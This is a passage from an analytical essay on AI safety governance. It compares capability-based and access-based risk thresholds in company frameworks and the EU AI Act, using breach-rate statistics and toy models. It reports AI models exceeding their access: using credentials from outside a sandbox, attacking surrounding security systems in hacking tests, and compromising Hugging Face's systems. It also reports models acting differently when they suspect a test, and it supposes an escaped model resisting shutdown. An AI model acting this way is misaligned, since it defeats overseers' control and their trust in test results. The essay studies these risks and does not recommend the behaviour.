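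Yudkowsky and Soares give an example of a theory that passes many tests and then fails. They imagine aliens who promise Earth great wealth for making an interstellar delivery, but will destroy the planet if the delivery fails. Newton's physics has passed a huge number of tests, and the scientists want to launch. But relying on Newton's physics would send the spacecraft off course near the speed of light. The only warnings would be small anomalies, such as a slight error in the predicted orbit of Mercury.

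The example supports Yudkowsky and Soares only up to a point, because researchers who took the anomalies seriously could have learned about the problem without launching anything. Many things also work in new conditions, and another participant in the online discussion observed that a machine built in America usually works in Australia. Like the comparison with space probes, the example of the anomalies shows that the last step could be dangerous, but not how likely that is.

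Many of today's models seem to break rules even when they have little to gain, which is some evidence that they are not waiting for a better chance of success. If rule-breaking became rare just as models got better at judging their chances, the good record would be harder to interpret.

### What test results can show about access

Researchers can measure how often a model goes beyond the access people intended, but a low rate does not show that the model will never do so. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that in Anthropic's tests in a deliberately weakened sandbox, Mythos 5 used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 39% of scenarios. Mythos 5.2 did so in 3.1%, about the same as the 3.3% for Opus 5.5, another Anthropic model.

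The fall from 39% to 3.1% is a large improvement, but a 3.1% rate still means about a 96% chance of at least one breach in 100 independent scenarios. A well-built sandbox would presumably stop some of those attempts, so the figures are better evidence of the models' tendencies than of whether strong security would hold.

If a model made no breach in 3,000 independent trials, researchers could be 95% confident that its true breach rate was below about one in 1,000, which would still allow up to about 1,000 breaches in a million similar tasks. They would need about three million trials without a breach to bring the limit down to one in a million. A company might manage that within a few weeks for short automated tests, but not for tasks that each take a month.

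The trials also have to resemble real use, and a model may behave differently if it suspects it is being tested. Mythos 5.2 voiced this suspicion more often than other recent Claude models, which Anthropic says makes its real-world behavior harder to predict. In *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), AISI found that a pre-release version considered the possibility that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases. The fall in breaches may therefore reflect better behavior, better recognition of tests, or both.

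One participant in the discussion of Barak's argument described how this could mislead a company. The company notices a fault but underinvests in solving it until the fault gets in the way of using the model. It then applies a fix that makes the fault rarer without removing it. The model becomes usable, but the fault is now harder to detect, and the company moves on to a more capable model. Researchers could use this period to look for the cause of a fault instead of only measuring how often it occurs, but that takes longer and gives the company fewer results to justify the delay.

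### Whether delay makes the first failure larger

Preventing small failures could also allow a larger one. In the philosophy paper *AI Safety: A Climb to Armageddon?*, Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne compare AI to a rock climber who is certain to fall. Four feet up, she asks for chalk, which would help her climb higher but could not prevent the fall. It would be kinder to refuse, since a fall now would only break a few bones, while a later one could kill her.

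Their argument against AI safety measures has four premises:

1. An AI safety failure will certainly occur. (They define a failure as an event directly responsible for at least 10,000 deaths.)
2. The more powerful people expect AI to be when it first fails, the worse they should expect things to go.
3. Safety measures increase the expected power of AI at the first failure.
4. People should not do something if they expect it to make things worse.

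If all four are true, people should not take safety measures of this kind. Cappelen and colleagues present the argument as a puzzle in which supporters of AI safety must say which premise they reject. Some might argue that failure is not certain, since safety can improve faster than danger grows. Others might accept that failure is coming but try to limit its damage, or argue that the first failure is the wrong thing to focus on.

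Suppose the first failure is certain without a safety measure, and the measure would delay it, making it less likely but ten times as deadly. The measure reduces expected deaths only if it brings the chance of failure below 10%. If the early failure would kill 10,000 people and the delayed one would kill all eight billion, the chance would have to be below one in 800,000.

Cappelen and colleagues doubt that safety can become so reliable, because it depends on fallible people and devices and requires precise control, while a powerful system can do damage even by acting at random. More capable AI could help with safety as well as cause harm, but even if these effects were usually balanced, a brief imbalance could be disastrous. Prolonging the period in which AI is capable but not yet powerful has the same difficulty. With a 1% chance each month of a serious lapse, there would be a 45% chance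 of at least one within five years. Holding off the danger indefinitely, as Stix and colleagues hope to do, would require avoiding a fatal lapse for even longer.

However, the calculation assumes that the early failure replaces the later one. If nobody changes anything after the first 10,000 deaths, the larger disaster can still follow. The early failure helps only if people learn from it or stop. In 2026, companies paused and tightened security after incidents that did far less harm, so people may not need a failure that large to respond.

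The third premise is also doubtful for measures that limit access. Cappelen and colleagues discuss how powerful an AI system is, which includes both its capability and what it can reach. In the toy model, a system with a capability of 35 and 0.1 units of access scores 3.5, while one with a capability of 10 and 1 unit of access scores 10. A company that confines the more capable system can therefore see more advanced failures at lower stakes. This is more like having the climber practise difficult moves close to the ground than giving her chalk.

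The objection regains much of its strength when the confinement ends. If the company gave the stronger system four units of access all at once, its score would jump from 3.5 to 140, past the critical level of 100. Nobody would have had a chance to see how it behaved with half a unit or with two. The company could avoid this by trying to provoke failures during the window and then adding access in small steps, stopping whenever a failure appeared. But after months of delay, with rivals close behind, it would be under great pressure to skip some steps.

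## Safety rules based on capability and rules based on access

A company that expects to face pressure can decide in advance what would make it stop. The leading AI companies have written safety frameworks for this purpose, and GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* describes such frameworks as a foundation for AI laws in California, New York and the European Union. Most of the rules in these frameworks take effect when a model becomes able to do something dangerous. Other proposals base their rules on what people give a model access to.

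### The companies' thresholds

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets two capability levels, High and Critical, for biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. One way for a model to reach Critical in cybersecurity is to "identify and develop functional zero-day exploits of all severity levels" in many well-protected real systems without human help. A zero-day exploit attacks a flaw that the software's makers don't know about. A model that reaches High needs safeguards before release. A model that reaches Critical also needs safeguards during development, and OpenAI is supposed to halt development until it has specified them.

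OpenAI first had to apply the Critical level in August 2026, when it announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that its model Astra had reached that level. It restricted Astra's network and tool access, monitored the model more closely and paused any internal work on it that did not yet meet the new requirements. OpenAI confirmed the rating on September 1 in *Path to Astra* (2026). It released the model broadly two days later because it judged the safeguards sufficient, but limited access to Astra's most advanced cybersecurity skills to a smaller group of users.

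A capability threshold determined when OpenAI acted, but much of its response was to restrict access. OpenAI also assumes some access in the threshold itself, which it explains as what Astra can do "with the right tools and access". A model could therefore be Critical even while it is isolated from other systems. This is sensible, since somebody may connect the model later.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in force since July, mixes the two kinds of rule more openly, in a table of "capability or usage" thresholds. One threshold covers AI able to "fully automate, or otherwise dramatically accelerate" the work of large teams of leading researchers in fields such as weapons, energy or AI. For AI research, Anthropic will treat this threshold as met if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times the cost, or if AI doubles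 the pace of progress. Cotra thinks this doubling has already happened at Anthropic. The company's plan for this level includes logging all critical development work, ambitious security research, systematic alignment tests and outside review of its risk reports.

In its original policy, Anthropic promised to pause if protections were not ready. It now promises to delay only in certain circumstances, such as when it has a clear lead over its competitors. It argues that if careful developers paused alone, the least careful ones would set the pace of development.

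Another threshold in the same table applies to AI systems that are "highly relied on and have extensive access to sensitive assets". These systems meet it with only a moderate ability to pursue goals and deceive people, if they could plausibly commit sabotage that would make a later global catastrophe much more likely. Anthropic expects the threshold to apply first to systems used inside AI companies, because those systems could interfere with how people train and test their successors. Of the companies' rules, this one is closest to the idea of a critical regime because it depends on reliance, access and capability together.

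Google DeepMind uses "critical capability levels". A 2025 version of the level for AI research, quoted by Stix and colleagues, applies when a model "has been used to accelerate AI development" and progress has become substantially faster than in the past. This wording is odd for a capability threshold, because a model that could speed up research but was not used would not meet it. Reaching a level calls for a plan to reduce the risk, and Google DeepMind (2025) extended its safety reviews for this kind of capability to large-scale internal use. In April 2026 the company merged this category with misalignment and added "tracked capability levels" in certain fields. *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a commentary on that revision, calls it an improvement but finds that the framework still relies on internal judgment with little outside accountability. Much the same is true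 of the other two companies. OpenAI's leaders can reject their safety group's advice, and Anthropic's chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer decide whether a risk assessment is good enough.

### Ten to the twenty-fifth

The European Union's AI Act uses a cruder measure. It presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. A common estimate of that number is six times the model's parameters times its training tokens. A model with 100 billion parameters and 20 trillion tokens comes to 1.2 × 10²⁵, which is above the threshold. With half the data, it would be below. The developer of a model above the threshold must notify the European Commission within two weeks, evaluate the model, reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure. The developer may also argue that the model is an exception.

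Training compute is a practical measure because a developer knows it before training ends, an outsider can estimate it from the hardware, and it avoids disputes about which scaffold to use in a test. But it does not change when a company gives the model a login, and it becomes a worse guide to capability as developers fit more ability into smaller models. The Commission can also designate a model below the compute threshold, using criteria that include the model's autonomy, the tools it can use and how many businesses use it. European law can therefore take access into account, but only if the Commission decides to do so, whereas the presumption based on compute is automatic.

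OpenAI has written a separate document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, for the Act. Unlike the company's own framework, this document depends on the legal compute thresholds.

The *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, the Commission's voluntary 2025 guide to complying with the Act, goes further than the Act on access. Its list of risk sources includes a model's access to tools, computing power and physical systems such as critical infrastructure, as well as the level of human oversight and the way the developer releases the model. Developers who sign the code agree to test a model with tools and scaffolds like those they expect people to use. They also agree to run lighter tests throughout the model's life, at trigger points that can include new affordances or wider user access.

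However, under the code, developers also define risk tiers to help them decide whether to proceed. They must define these tiers by capability and may add other measures. A new affordance can therefore prompt another test, but the result may matter only if it reveals more capability.

### Rules about access

Stix and colleagues, at Apollo Research, propose starting with rules based on access. They think rules based on capability would be ideal but that policymakers cannot use them yet. Researchers have not agreed on which capabilities an AI would need to escape human control, which skills make up each capability, or what level of each would be dangerous. For example, they disagree about whether an AI that survives on its own would be dangerous only if it could also copy itself. Setting a separate threshold for each skill can also miss a dangerous combination. Companies also measure the same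 danger differently. In 2025 Anthropic's threshold for AI research was a model that could do the work of an entry-level remote researcher, while Google DeepMind's was a measured acceleration in progress.

Astra is partial evidence against this. OpenAI's threshold was precise enough that the company changed how it handled a model within days. But OpenAI had not rated any model Critical when its agents compromised Hugging Face's systems last summer, so its strictest rules did not apply to the models involved.

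Stix and colleagues recommend asking whether a task needs each affordance, listing everything the system could do with it, and using permissions to block as many uses the task doesn't require as possible. They call for special care in high-stakes settings, such as critical infrastructure, the military and AI research, where a malfunction would do severe damage and could spread before anyone had time to respond. In any setting, they want companies to work out beforehand whether one failure could set off others. They would forbid some uses, such as direct control of nuclear weapons, whatever the benefits.

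They say these measures are practical and don't require complex or costly technology. OpenAI's experience suggests otherwise, at least for AI research. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports that isolating the company's research systems caused "great cost and delays". OpenAI estimates that its new monitoring takes about 20% as much computing power as the work it monitors. Confining an agent that writes and runs code all day is much harder than withholding a login from a customer service chatbot.

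Stix and colleagues concede that these limits may eventually fail because of economic pressure and more capable systems. Their rules are therefore meant for the period when people still decide what access a system has.

Microsoft has drafted a different kind of rule, which governs how its own models behave. THE Journal's *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control* (2026) describes a code that ranks human control above capability, autonomy and finishing a task. A model must accept being shut down, and must fail at a task rather than work around the rules. As of September, Microsoft had not yet used the draft in training, but it plans to use a revised version to guide development from 2027.

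Such a code tries to change what a model tends to do, and restricts it only if the training works. OpenAI has measured behavior similar to what Microsoft wants to prevent. It gave models very difficult hacking exercises and a chance to attack the surrounding security systems instead of solving the task. GPT-5.6 Sol, without its usual safeguards, tried this in 56% of the tests, while Astra never did. Training can apparently make a large difference, though a model may also hold back because it recognises the test. A code of conduct is therefore useful in addition to limits on access, but it is not a good reason to remove those limits.

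### A model in a laboratory and a program on the grid

Suppose a company trains a model with 5 × 10²⁶ operations, fifty times the European threshold, and uses it only for its own research. Suppose also that a utility lets a small program open and close circuit breakers across a national power grid without human approval. Training the program took 10²⁰ operations, a hundred-thousandth of the threshold.

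The AI Act has separate rules for high-risk uses, including safety components in the supply of electricity. As adopted in 2024, it describes these components as systems that protect infrastructure but are not needed for it to function. A program that runs the whole grid might therefore fall outside the definition, even though its failure would do more damage than a safety component's. The high-risk rules do not apply yet, because an amendment has postponed them to December 2027 for uses like electricity supply, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

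| Rule | Highly capable model inside a company | Modest program running a grid |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's Critical threshold | Applies even if OpenAI never releases the model | Does not apply |
| Anthropic's threshold for high-stakes settings | Applies if the company relies on the model and gives it sensitive access | Probably does not apply, since the program cannot deceive anyone |
| EU compute threshold | The model exceeds it, but the duties are unclear if it never reaches the market | Does not apply |
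| EU rules for high-risk uses | Do not apply | May apply from December 2027 |
| Stix and colleagues' recommendations | Apply, with special care if the model does AI research | Apply, with special care |
| Microsoft's draft code | Applies only to Microsoft's own models | Does not apply |

Rules based on capability hardly cover the grid at all. The companies' frameworks apply only to their own models, and the utility may have written its program itself. Even if OpenAI had built the program, its framework would not cover the danger. A long national blackout could meet OpenAI's definition of severe harm, which is thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. But the company tracks only dangers that the tools of 2021 did not already pose, and bad control software could black out a country long before then.

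Stix and colleagues' approach covers the grid, but cutting the program's access to the minimum would help less than it might seem, because the program needs to control the breakers to run the grid. To limit that control, the utility would have to change the task, for instance by giving the program one region at a time or having an engineer approve large changes.

Rules based on access work less well for the model in the laboratory. Suppose the company only lets it answer researchers' questions in text. That is about as little access as a useful system can have, so a reviewer might reasonably approve the arrangement. But if the model is like the strong adviser in the toy model, it can use that access to get more. Somebody could also steal its weights and run it without the company's restrictions. A capability threshold would require better security in either case, before anyone noticed a problem.

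The two gaps are not equally serious. The blackout might kill a great many people, but engineers could disconnect the program and it would not resist. An escaped model that was capable enough might stop them from disconnecting it. The capability rule is therefore more important for preventing an irreversible catastrophe, although the access rule may well prevent more accidents over the next few years.

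### A combined trigger

Using both rules together would still miss some critically dangerous systems. In the toy model, regulators might apply a capability rule at 40, the strength of the security, and an access rule at four units. A system with a capability of 35 and three units of access would trigger neither rule, yet its score, capability multiplied by access, would be 105, above the critical level of 100. A rule that took effect at a score of 50 would cover this system by a wide margin.

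The combined rule would not be enough by itself either. A system with a capability of 45 and one unit of access scores only 45, but it can get past the security and acquire more access. Regulators would have to keep the capability rule for systems like that and add the combined rule for weaker ones.

Under a combined rule, the more capable a system is, the less access people may safely give it. ExxonMobil's framework does the opposite and allows more autonomy for systems with higher capability ratings. Both approaches can make sense, since ExxonMobil mainly wants to prevent mistakes by incompetent systems, while the combined rule protects against a competent system that acts against people. A company that used only ExxonMobil's kind of rule would allow the most autonomy for the systems best able to abuse it.

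OpenAI already has something like a trigger that combines capability and access. Before last summer, it concentrated its monitoring on internal deployments and its largest training runs because these could combine advanced capabilities with access to tools and sensitive systems. The principle was sound, but the monitoring did not cover every run that used tools. The agents that compromised Hugging Face were taking a test of their hacking skills. OpenAI believes the safeguards on its public products at the time would have prevented the incident.

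The new rule leaves less to judgment. OpenAI now requires monitoring for all reinforcement learning and evaluations that involve tools, for any model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. For Astra, it requires monitoring whenever the model uses tools. If an alert suggests that a model has crossed a critical security boundary, staff are expected to pause the work unless they can establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. Applying this rule takes only a rough ranking of models and a yes-or-no answer about tools, so it is much easier than calculating a product of two numbers that nobody can measure.

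Someone has to be able to see both a model's capability and its access, and inside an AI company that is mostly the company itself. Outsiders usually learn about its systems from reports. Anthropic publishes a risk report every three to six months, which may describe the situation as it was up to 30 days earlier. It also promises a separate analysis within 30 days of deciding that an internal model poses significantly greater risks of certain kinds. That may be fast enough to track capability, which changes when a company trains a new model, but it may be too slow to track access, because staff can grant an existing model a new permission in a minute.

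People who work on site could follow such changes more closely. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced in November that Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire would assess its models, safeguards and monitoring from inside the company. If the assessors can see permission records as well as test results, they could check a combined trigger. But this is a pilot that OpenAI set up, so it is too early to know what would happen if they found a violation that was expensive to fix.

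When an AI company supplies a model to a power utility, the company knows how the model performed in tests but may not know what the utility has connected it to. The utility knows which breakers the model controls but cannot test a frontier model for hacking skill. A regulator could require the developer to supply a capability rating with the model and the utility to report what the model controls. This seems feasible for power grids, because they have few operators and governments already regulate them. It would be unworkable for the millions of people who connect a model to their email.

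An open model's rating could be distributed with its weights. A grid operator could then look up how much access the model may have, but a hobbyist could ignore the rating without anyone finding out. To account for hobbyists, a regulator would have to assume that somebody will give the model every kind of access a private person can provide, and judge it by its capability alone.
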